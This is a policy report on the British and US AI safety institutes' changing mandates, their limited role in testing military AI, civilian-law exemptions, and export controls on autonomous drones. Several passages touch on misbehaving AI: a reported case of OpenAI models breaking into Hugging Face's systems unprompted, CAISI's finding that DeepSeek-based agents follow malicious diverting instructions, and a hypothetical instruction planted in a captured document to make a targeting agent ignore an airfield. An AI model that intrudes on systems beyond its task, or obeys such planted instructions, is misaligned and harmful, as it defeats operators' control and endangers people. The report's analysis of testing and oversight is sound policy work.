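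A British mandate to study a threat is much less useful if Washington objects to the institute testing American models, even commercial ones. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The institute wrote that month that no organization outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a general block by the Trump administration, but British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

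### Making a weapon and operating one

When the institutes' documents mention weapons, they nearly always refer to the risk that somebody might use AI to make or obtain one, such as an extremist learning from a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. They rarely refer to AI that operates a weapon, such as software that steers a drone, picks out a truck and attacks it.

Testers can measure how much a model helps people make a weapon by asking it technical questions, or by giving two groups the same laboratory task and letting only one use the model. If that group does much better, the model is dangerous. Testers of AI that operates a weapon want a high score, because a low one means the AI would attack the wrong targets. A model that refuses every question about pathogens could still mistake one bus in ten for a rocket launcher.

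Finding errors in targeting software would also require an institute to examine the state's own forces, whereas testing whether AI models help people with pathogens is directed at the state's enemies.

The distinction does not hold for cyberattacks, because an AI agent that finds a flaw in a network, writes code to exploit it and then breaks in has both made the weapon and used it. Both institutes study this ability because criminals or hostile states could use it. But Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so the attack software the institutes understand best falls outside the main US rules on autonomous weapons.

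### How the UK institute's remit changed

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Testers would examine whether a model could help malicious people with hacking, biology, chemistry, disinformation or "weapons acquisition". They would also study effects on society, including biased answers and systemic discrimination. They would try to break the safeguards that companies build into models, and look for abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

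Even this broad remit left out the weapons that the British state operates, because weapons acquisition covers only obtaining a weapon. The paper also limited the institute's powers. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and has no say over whether a company releases a model.

The AI Safety Institute's early recruitment followed its remit. In a progress report in early 2024, the institute said it had hired 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

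On 14 February 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. According to the release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

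Ministers were still concerned about loss of control, although the press release does not mention it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He also said that every model the scientists had tested was vulnerable to attacks that get around its safeguards.

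The first research grants after the change addressed similar topics. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human oversight.

The institute has since moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 the government broke up the science and technology department, which had housed the institute, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains. Two months later the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's warnings may now reach the prime minister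 faster, but it is also closer to the people whose policies its findings could embarrass.

### How the US institute's remit changed

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The White House initially wanted it to write guidance on dangerous capabilities, algorithmic discrimination, and labeling AI-generated content.

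National Security Memorandum 25, which Joe Biden signed in October 2024, gave the institute the more specific task of testing advanced models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and for their ability to act autonomously. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks. The institute also had to write guidance on misuse such as harassment and impersonation.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for hidden backdoors in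 foreign systems and represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to test for safety and vulnerabilities.

The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" could exclude many of them. Testers can already show that a model writes working attack code. They find it harder to show in advance that a future model would escape its operators' control. This objection is weaker now that OpenAI has admitted that its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

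CAISI is also much smaller than its British counterpart. Its funding is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which calls CAISI by a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The two remits compared

The table shows which risks the governments named when they founded and renamed the institutes. The earlier US column combines the 2023 announcement with the 2024 instructions.

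| Risk | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, 2023–2024 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crime | Partly, mainly cybercrime | Yes, including fraud and child sexual abuse | Partly, harassment and impersonation | Not named |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, in Kyle's speech | Partly, models' ability to act autonomously | Not named |
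| Bias | Yes | Explicitly left out | Yes, algorithmic discrimination | Not named, but foreign influence is |
| Military weapons | No | No | Partly, through a group of agencies | Not named |

Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack appear in all four columns, and bias is the clearest example of a topic that was dropped. Military weapons were never part of either institute's core work, so the renamings did not remove them.

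### What the institutes have published

The recent work of Britain's AI Security Institute mostly matches its new mandate. Its website features a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the closed models of leading companies. In tests of hacking ability, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The result matters for security because no company can switch off a downloaded model that criminals are using.

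The institute's large study of political persuasion fits the mandate less well. The scientists had chatbots discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how much the conversations changed their views. The techniques that made the chatbots most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Persuasion was a named topic in the 2023 paper but not in the 2025 press release. The study may have begun under the old remit, but its publication in *Science* suggests that the scientists kept some freedom to choose their subjects.

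The institute's most influential recent document is a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about loss of control of AI. The institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though this "remain[s] highly uncertain", and that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 and made control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. In this case, the institute influenced which risks ministers prioritised.

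Burnham directed his call for human control at the companies that develop the most advanced models and may soon let AI build its own successors. One of his principles, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that AI should do what people want and that they should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. A similar principle for drones would require clear controls and a working way to stop an attack, which Directive 3000.09 already requires of some weapons. But the institute's promised proposals for international standards concern the most advanced models.

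CAISI's best-known publication of 2025, a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, also matches its mandate closely. AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party, so it still studies political slant when that slant comes from a foreign rival.

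Neither institute has published a test of a weapon or of military targeting software, but this does not rule out secret work. When Kyle told the British institute to test models from every country, he said it would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

### Links to the defense ministries

The UK institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organization. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) described their task as assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. Dual-use knowledge has both civilian and military applications, such as chemistry that can yield either a pesticide or a nerve agent. Defense scientists therefore help the institute assess civilian models, but there is no public sign that the institute's scientists help assess the military's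 own systems.

The American link went slightly further. In November 2024 the US institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included "conventional military capabilities" as well as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. One of its aims was to stop adversaries from misusing American AI, so it was probably meant to focus more on how a model could help a foreign army than on whether an American weapon worked.

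TRAINS still gave the institute a useful connection to the Pentagon. Its Pentagon members included the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which gives guidance on testing AI in weapons. If the institute found a better way to test image recognition, the officials who could apply it to drones were already in the group. Lutnick did not mention TRAINS in his statement, but he told CAISI to develop tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

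NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, gives the main role in national security testing to agencies other than CAISI, the civilian institute. It leaves standard test methods to the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of national intelligence, and Trump did not address it to the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. It also rescinds Biden's memorandum of October 2024, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes, and with it the instructions that had given the institute a formal part in this testing. CAISI can continue its tests under the Commerce Department's own authority, but Biden's memorandum no longer backs them.

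The same memorandum directs several agencies, including the NSA through its AI Security Center, to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint "red-team exercises", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing, so a developer may now have to deal with both CAISI and the NSA. The developer might reasonably pay more attention to the NSA, which has secret intelligence and belongs to a department that buys the developer's products.

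Giving the methods to the NSA makes sense for secret systems, since its staff already have clearances and know how foreign states attack software. It also means the Defense Department will help set the standards for its own AI. The American privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. An outside tester could reduce some of that distrust, but the memorandum does not require one.

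### Military exemptions in civilian AI law

Civilian law gives outsiders little help in examining military AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by private companies or by armies.

The effect of the exemption depends on the word "exclusively". Suppose a company sells the same image-recognition program to farmers for counting cattle and to an army for finding tanks. The act applies to the program because it also has a civilian purpose, but the army may use it for targeting without following the act. If the company instead makes a separate version for the army alone, that version is exempt, but the act begins to apply if the army later passes it to the police.

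The exemption refers to AI systems, and the act treats general-purpose models separately. A company that sells a language model to the European public therefore seems to keep its duties even if a defense ministry also buys the model. The company must document the model and, if the model is among the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks. Those assessments would not cover what happens once a contractor connects the model to a database of targets.

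The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain and the United States signed in September 2024, entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence". States may also exempt activities that protect their national security, but these must still respect international law, including human rights. The convention may therefore place a weak condition on a spy agency's surveillance program, but it places none on an army's targeting program.

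European lawmakers had good reasons to exempt military AI from the AI Act. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and rules designed for recruitment software would be poorly suited to missiles. The act's preamble calls international law the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But the act gives regulators the power to demand documents and test results, and international humanitarian law has no inspectors with comparable powers. The exemption therefore usually leaves the armed forces to check their own AI, unless a parliament or a court intervenes.

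### The case against the narrower mandates

Critics in Britain objected most strongly to the agency's decision to drop its focus on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned". Other experts feared that the government was turning from safety to national security.

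The government denied that much had changed. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that it had focused on security "from the start" (Fortune, 2025). These claims are only partly true. The 2023 paper discussed hacking and biology at length, but it also promised tests for discrimination, and the institute had recruited a research director for societal impacts.

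Kyle had a better argument about who should do the work. In his speech he said that the institute's scientists were "not politicians" and should not decide what counts as bias. He explained in his letter that other programs in his department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI. Many universities can study bias, but they cannot study secret intelligence about pathogens as a government body can. However, the government broke up Kyle's department in July 2026, and the fact sheet on the change listed a new home for the institute but not for research on bias.

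Bias also matters more for weapons than the debate suggested. In software testing, bias often means that a program makes more errors about some groups than others, and lawyers reviewing a weapon need to know if it does. A tester of Israel's Lavender program, for example, would want to know whether it was wrong more often about men who shared a phone with relatives or had the same name as a fighter. Researchers who can check whether recruitment software treats two groups equally already have many of the skills needed to find out.

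In the United States, Lutnick presented the change as an end to restrictions on companies, complaining that others had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, sees a shift from public accountability and reducing long-term risks to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". By contrast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

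The table supports both views. CAISI kept the tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and these probably helped it survive a change of government that ended much of Biden's AI policy. But its new duties create a conflict of interest, because having to promote American technology abroad gives it a reason to publicize the failures of Chinese models more than those of American ones. The DeepSeek comparison does not prove bias, since the Chinese models may have been less secure, but CAISI would be more credible if it published equally detailed criticism of an American model.

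Nuala Polo, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a different complaint when Narayan announced new protections in October 2026. She said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A wider mandate would not solve this problem, because an institute allowed to study targeting software but unable to demand a copy would still depend on the goodwill of the people it was checking.

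### Four options for an institute

A government that wants its AI institute to do something about military AI, or to avoid it on purpose, can choose among four approaches.

| Option | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of weapons | Matches present staff | Few new secrets | No ties to weapons programs, and no check on them | Protects its civilian reputation |
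| Lend test methods to defense | Strong on language models and agents, weak on sensors | Methods can be public, results usually not | The military decides how to use the methods | Some risk if the military cites the institute's name |
| Test general-purpose models that defense buys | Close to present work | Results for the commercial version can be public | The institute reaches its own conclusions | Good if it publishes failures |
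| Test weapons outright | Needs engineers, lawyers and test ranges | Almost everything secret | An outside check only if it can publish or refuse approval | Greatest risk |

Staying out of military work is a reasonable choice. The institute depends on scientists who might not work for a weapons program and on companies that give it their models voluntarily, and foreign governments may be more willing to share results with a civilian body. However, armed forces already use general-purpose models, so an institute that ignores military use leaves out an important use of the technology it knows best.

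Testing weapons outright would be a poor use of a small institute. Showing that a drone is 99% reliable would take 299 flights. If each flight cost $20,000, an invented figure, the total would be about $6 million, more than half of CAISI's annual funding, and the tests would cover only one version of one drone. The staff would also have to learn about radar, explosives and tactics, which military test centers already understand. If all results stayed secret, the public would have to trust the institute as it now has to trust the ministry.

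Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office are still a reason to give an outside body this role, but restoring that office would cost less than building a second one inside a civilian institute.

Lending test methods to the military is inexpensive and could start at once. For example, CAISI's test for malicious instructions would suit the network of AI agents that the Pentagon plans for targeting. An enemy could plant an instruction to ignore a certain airfield in a document that the military later captures and gives to an agent. The institute could publish the method and let cleared staff run it on secret software. But the military could use an easy version of the test, or stop after a bad result, and nobody outside would know.

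Testing the general-purpose models that militaries buy is the most promising option, because it uses the institute's existing skills and can produce results the public can read. After the Minab strike, it would be useful to test whether a model detects that a record is out of date. Testers could invent 1,000 building records, add recent evidence that contradicts the entry to 100 of them, such as a description of a playground at a supposed barracks, and count how many of those 100 the model flags.

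Suppose the model flags 70 of the 100 outdated records and also raises 90 false alarms among the other 900. Officers would learn that it misses about 30% of outdated records, give or take nine percentage points. They would also have 160 alerts to check, which would take nearly 27 hours at ten minutes each, and fewer than half of the alerts would be justified. None of these figures would reveal a military secret, and a commander who knew them could not reasonably treat the absence of an alert as proof that the intelligence was sound.

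This option has limits too. The military version of a model can differ from the commercial one, as Claude Gov does, so the institute would need permission to repeat the most important tests on the classified network. A developer might refuse to cooperate if it could lose a defense contract over a bad result. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company might also worry that a published weakness would give officials a reason to exclude it.

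A test of the model alone also cannot show how people use it. To find the kind of overreliance reported at Minab, testers would have to watch officers use the complete system under time pressure, and only the armed forces can allow that.

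## Export controls on autonomous weapons and their components

A government's rules on human control and testing bind only its own forces, so once a company sells a weapon abroad, the buyer's rules apply. The exporting government has its best chance to set limits when it decides whether to license the sale. But licensing rules mostly depend on a weapon's range, payload and components, and rarely on whether it selects its own targets.

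### How a license decision works

The United States decides on an arms export in roughly the following order, and other large exporters take similar steps:

1. The exporter classifies the item. The State Department licenses items on the US Munitions List, while the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and some less sensitive military items.
2. The exporter names the buyer, the final user and the intended use, and officials check all three.
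3. Officials apply the presumption that fits the item and the destination. They may start out in favor of approval, start out against it, or weigh each case without a fixed starting point.
4. If they approve the sale, they attach conditions, such as a promise not to resell the weapon without US permission.
5. After delivery, US staff may visit the buyer to check on the weapons.

Inspection after delivery is the weakest step in export control for autonomous weapons. Inspectors mainly count weapons and look at how the buyer stores them, because the checks are meant to prevent theft and resale. They cannot learn from a serial number whether an officer approved a drone's targets, and they cannot inspect a drone that has exploded on impact.

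### What each regime controls

| Regime | Force | Main test for drones | Does autonomy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Political commitment by 35 states | Range and payload | Only autonomous flight, in drones with large spray tanks |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Political commitment by 42 states | Military design, or endurance for civilian drones | Not for choosing targets |
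| Arms Trade Treaty | Binding on its parties | Risk of war crimes and other serious abuses | Not named |
| US Munitions List | US law | Military design or armament | Yes, for swarming and a few other functions |
| US dual-use list | US law | Endurance, range and sensors | Not for choosing targets |

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) was created in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. Its strictest group, Category I, covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The MTCR guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose. Category II includes drones that fly at least 300 km with a smaller payload, and governments review these case by case. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that a drone below both thresholds is outside the regime.

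These thresholds are a poor guide to the danger that modern attack drones pose to civilians. Iran's Shahed-136 would fall into Category II because it carries a warhead of about 50 kg for well over 1,000 km, yet Russia has used drones of this type against Ukrainian cities since 2022.

Under US rules, a drone's range is the longest one-way flight it could make, regardless of the limits of its radio link. A drone that can fly 400 km therefore has a range of 400 km even if its operator loses contact after 100 km. This is a test of capability, like the one in the CCW experts' text, but it measures distance rather than independence from an operator.

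The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, maintains one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods. Its members include Russia and Türkiye but not China or Israel. They set the lists by consensus, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. The munitions list covers military drones and software for them.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is the only international export control regime built around the harm an export might do. A party must refuse an export if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. It must also refuse if there is an overriding risk of serious violations of humanitarian law that safeguards cannot reduce. An official could reasonably count unreliable target recognition as part of that risk. However, the treaty covers only conventional weapons, their ammunition and certain parts, not stand-alone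 targeting software. Russia never signed the treaty. The United States, Türkiye and Israel signed but did not ratify it, and President Trump renounced the US signature in 2019.

### Where autonomy itself appears

The US Munitions List, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), contains the clearest controls on autonomy. One entry covers flight control and vehicle management systems for drones "with swarming capability". These drones interact without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation. They must also be able to adapt in real time to changes around them or, "if weaponized, coordinate targeting".

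The swarming entry concerns cooperation between drones, so it would cover software that lets 20 drones divide a column of tanks among themselves. It would not seem to cover 20 drones that each picked a tank without communicating, although these might be more dangerous because several could attack the same wrong vehicle.

Other entries cover particular functions:

- flight controls that change an aircraft's path to avoid enemy threats without input from a pilot;
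- systems that let underwater vehicles detect and engage targets together;
- controls with which an uncrewed ship navigates by itself and obeys the rules of the sea;
- high-resolution radar that recognizes targets by their structure, for example by telling a tank from a car.

An ordinary video camera connected to image-recognition software can also distinguish a tank from a car, but the radar entry does not cover it. The list still covers armed drones that carry such a camera, because it includes every aircraft, with or without a pilot, that is armed or "specially designed to be used as a platform to deliver munitions". An armed drone therefore needs a license whether an operator or its software selects each target. Officials can consider that difference when they review the sale, but the classification does not require them to.

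An asterisk beside an entry marks significant military equipment. Buyers of this equipment must normally sign a promise not to transfer it to anyone else. Drones designed to carry weapons or other military equipment have an asterisk, but swarming flight controls sold separately do not.

### A small attack drone, part by part

A hypothetical US company builds a 7 kg quadcopter that flies for 25 minutes, has a range of 10 km and carries a small explosive charge. Apart from the charge, all its parts are commercial, and many come from China. The company sells the drone to a foreign army, whose operators mark each target on a screen. Six months later, the company sends a software update that lets the drone search for trucks by itself.

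| Element | Rule that covers it | What escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Complete armed drone | US and Wassenaar munitions lists | The MTCR does not apply, and the Arms Trade Treaty may not |
| Explosive charge | Munitions lists | Grenades that the buyer already owns |
| Airframe, motors and battery | Few rules, apart from sanctions and end-use checks | Most ordinary sales |
| Autopilot | Chinese export controls, if designed for drones | Free autopilot software |
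| Daylight camera | Usually none beyond sanctions and end-use checks | Most ordinary sales |
| Onboard computer | Sanctions and end-use checks | Thresholds for advanced AI chips |
| Update from the drone's maker | US munitions rules | Software that the maker did not write for this drone |
| Software that the buyer trains | Usually none | Published models and the buyer's own images |
| Order to let the drone choose targets | None | Everything |

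The Arms Trade Treaty takes its minimum definitions from a United Nations register that defines missiles as having a range of at least 25 km. A party may apply the treaty to smaller weapons, but the missile definition does not require it.

US munitions rules cover software directly related to a weapon on the US Munitions List, and sending that software abroad electronically counts as exporting it. A company that sends a software update to a drone it has sold abroad would therefore need approval, unless its existing license already covers updates. A license that permits "software maintenance" in general terms might let the company add autonomous target selection without new approval, while one that lists the drone's permitted functions would not.

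The buyer can also do without the company's update. Its engineers could download a published image-recognition model, train it on photographs of trucks and load it onto the drone's computer. US export rules generally do not cover published software, and no exporter takes part in the training.

The company could also sell the quadcopter unarmed, as a civilian drone. A US rule that took effect on 13 August 2026 removed national security controls from most civilian drones that fly for less than three hours, so sellers can now send them to most countries without a license. According to the law firm WSGR, sellers must still check for military users when selling to Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela. Other rules block sales to countries such as Russia and Iran.

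The same rule offers one way to control software. The Commerce Department says a drone may count as military if its maker gives a military customer's version even one minor feature that civilian versions lack. If the maker adds software that recognizes tanks at an army's request, that feature could make the whole drone a military item. But if the army buys the standard civilian model and later installs the software itself, the drone leaves the United States as a civilian item.

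A controlled sensor is much more likely to change how a drone is regulated. According to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*, the Commerce Department kept stricter controls on short-endurance drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation instruments because it feared that adversaries would buy cheap drones just to remove these parts. The rule protects valuable hardware, but software that lets an ordinary camera find targets may be free.

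### American policy on large drones

The State Department relaxed its rules for large drones before the Commerce Department did so for small ones. In July 2020, the United States began treating selected Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption of denial. The Biden administration kept this policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

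On 15 September 2025 the State Department began to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. It considers each sale under its general policy on conventional arms. Al-Monitor (2025) carried a Reuters report that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. It would also help manufacturers such as General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril sell their products through government-to-government deals.

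Comparing drones with fighters makes sense for the MQ-9, which a crew flies remotely and which returns to base. It makes less sense for a drone that picks its own targets, because a fighter has a pilot who can refuse to fire. Neither the old presumption of denial nor the new review depends on whether a drone picks its own targets, and the missile rules restricted some autonomous drones only because of their size.

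### Chips and model weights

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022, partly to slow China's military use of AI. They matter more for software in a headquarters than for software in a drone. Under the 2023 rules, a chip's score is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800, with a lower one of 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area. Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a computer module smaller than a credit card, performs about 100 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Its score is 100 × 8 = 800, half the lower threshold, yet it can run image recognition on a drone.

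A company that trains a large language model for military planning needs thousands of powerful chips, so export controls can slow that work or make it more expensive. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned exporters that they may need a license if they know a customer will use chips to train AI for military intelligence in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. But a data center can use the same chips to train a shopping assistant and a targeting model, and the seller may never find out about the military work.

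The department also loosened part of these controls in January 2026, when it replaced the presumption of denial for some advanced chips bound for China with case-by-case review. The conditions included screening by the buyer and independent testing of the chips in the United States.

In January 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would have exempted published weights. It also would not have covered the model in a truck-hunting drone, because training such a model takes only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations.

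### China, Türkiye and Israel

China makes many of the world's small drones and their parts, so its export controls affect even weapons built elsewhere. It revised these controls on 19 October 2026, with effect from 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that exporters need permission to sell drones that fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more, or autopilots specially designed for drones. Drones that last between 30 minutes and three hours and can fly in strong gusts qualify for a simpler procedure, in which the exporter files information before each shipment.

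One Chinese entry is similar to the American one on swarms. It covers radio equipment for controlled drones that lets a single ground station direct more than ten aircraft. The entry is based on the number of aircraft rather than their autonomy, and a swarm that coordinates itself after launch may not need such a station.

Since 5 August 2026, China has also conducted a strict case-by-case review of exports of listed drone items to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). The company in the example might therefore get a US license for its finished drone more easily than Chinese permission to import the autopilot.

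Türkiye requires arms exporters to get permission from its defense ministry, and it belongs to both the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Turkish company Baykar advertises a payload of about 1,500 kg for its Akıncı drone, three times the threshold for MTCR Category I, whose exports are subject to a presumption of denial. Baykar nevertheless signed a contract in 2023 to supply the Akıncı to Saudi Arabia. The MTCR leaves licensing decisions to each government and has no penalty for granting a license.

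Israel belongs to neither regime but follows their lists voluntarily. Under a 2007 law, an Israeli company needs one permit to market a weapon abroad and another to export it. The law followed a dispute over the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that Israel had sold to China in the 1990s. When China sent parts back for servicing in 2004, US officials objected because they believed Israel would upgrade them. The United States had no veto over the original sale, but it could threaten Israel's access to American weapons programs.

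### What documented transfers show

The best-known success of component controls also shows their limits. In October 2020, Canada suspended exports of camera and laser turrets to Türkiye after evidence emerged that Azerbaijan was using them on Turkish TB2 drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. Canada concluded that this use broke the assurances it had received and canceled the export permits in April 2021. The turrets were specialized and hard to replace quickly, but a Turkish company supplied a substitute, and Baykar, the TB2's manufacturer, kept selling the drone.

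Ordinary electronics are much harder to control. In January 2023, CNN reported on a Ukrainian intelligence assessment of a captured Shahed-136, an Iranian drone. Of the 52 components removed from it, 40 appeared to come from American companies, although Iran has been under US sanctions for decades. Distributors sell such parts by the million, and manufacturers rarely know who the final customer is.

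In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese-made board built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such finds, and a parts list does not show how well the drone chooses targets. But the discovery shows that export bans failed to keep a suitable computer out of the weapon.

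Even an arms embargo may not keep a finished weapon out of a country. A 2021 UN report treated the delivery of the Kargu-2 drone to Libya as a breach of the embargo there. The Kargu-2 weighs about 7 kg, so the export-control thresholds for missiles did not apply to it.

Armed groups have less need for smugglers because they can use commercial products. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters. The manufacturer DJI later added parts of Iraq and Syria to the areas where its software blocked flights, but users found ways around such limits. In Yemen, UN experts traced Houthi attack drones to Iranian designs and found commercial engines in them. These drones mostly flew to preset coordinates or under remote control. A group that can already build such a drone could add a small computer and published image-recognition software without buying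 anything on a munitions list.

Controlled technology can also spread when weapons are captured. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes a report that the United States had not given Ukraine large drones for fear that their technology would fall into enemy hands. License conditions cannot prevent capture, and armies lose small drones every day.

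These cases probably make controls look weaker than they are, since investigators examine weapons that reached a battlefield, while refused licenses usually stay secret. Controls may also raise prices or force a buyer to accept worse parts. Still, it is fairly clear that governments can delay the spread of large drones and specialized sensors for some years, because few companies make them. Governments have much less power over small drones and almost none over published software.

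### Tighter or looser rules

Supporters of looser rules argue that refusing a sale only sends the buyer to another supplier. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, wrote that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) was driving US partners "into the arms of China", which gained influence and intelligence by selling to them. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and describes the targeted spread of advanced US missiles and drones as "part of the solution". It calls for deeper reform of the regime's presumption of denial.

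The history of large drone sales supports the first argument. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought armed Chinese drones while the United States was refusing to sell them comparable American models. The refusals did not keep armed drones out of the Gulf, and the United States had no say in how the buyers used the Chinese ones.

But a seller gains influence only if it attaches conditions to the sale and is willing to enforce them. A government that loosens its rules to beat Turkish and Chinese competitors will be tempted to drop any conditions they do not impose. Dent and Rumley, analysts at the Washington Institute think tank, welcome the US reinterpretation but want the US government to combine it with updated nonproliferation standards and strong safeguards.

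Tighter rules make more sense where few suppliers exist and a mistake would do great harm. Large drones that search for targets over wide areas fit that description better than quadcopters. A government could also control certain functions more strictly than the aircraft itself. For example, it might sell an ally a long-range drone that attacks only marked targets, and require a separate decision before adding software that chooses targets. Such a rule would address autonomy directly, unlike a range limit of 300 km or a payload limit of 500 kg.

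### Human control and test evidence as license conditions

Governments already set conditions on how buyers use weapons. In its *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), the U.S. State Department accepted responsibility for both the sale and the "subsequent use" of exported American drones. Buyers had to agree to principles of proper use, including respect for humanitarian law and, where appropriate, training operators to avoid unintended harm. A new policy replaced this one in 2018, but a license could still require a similar promise that an operator will select every target.

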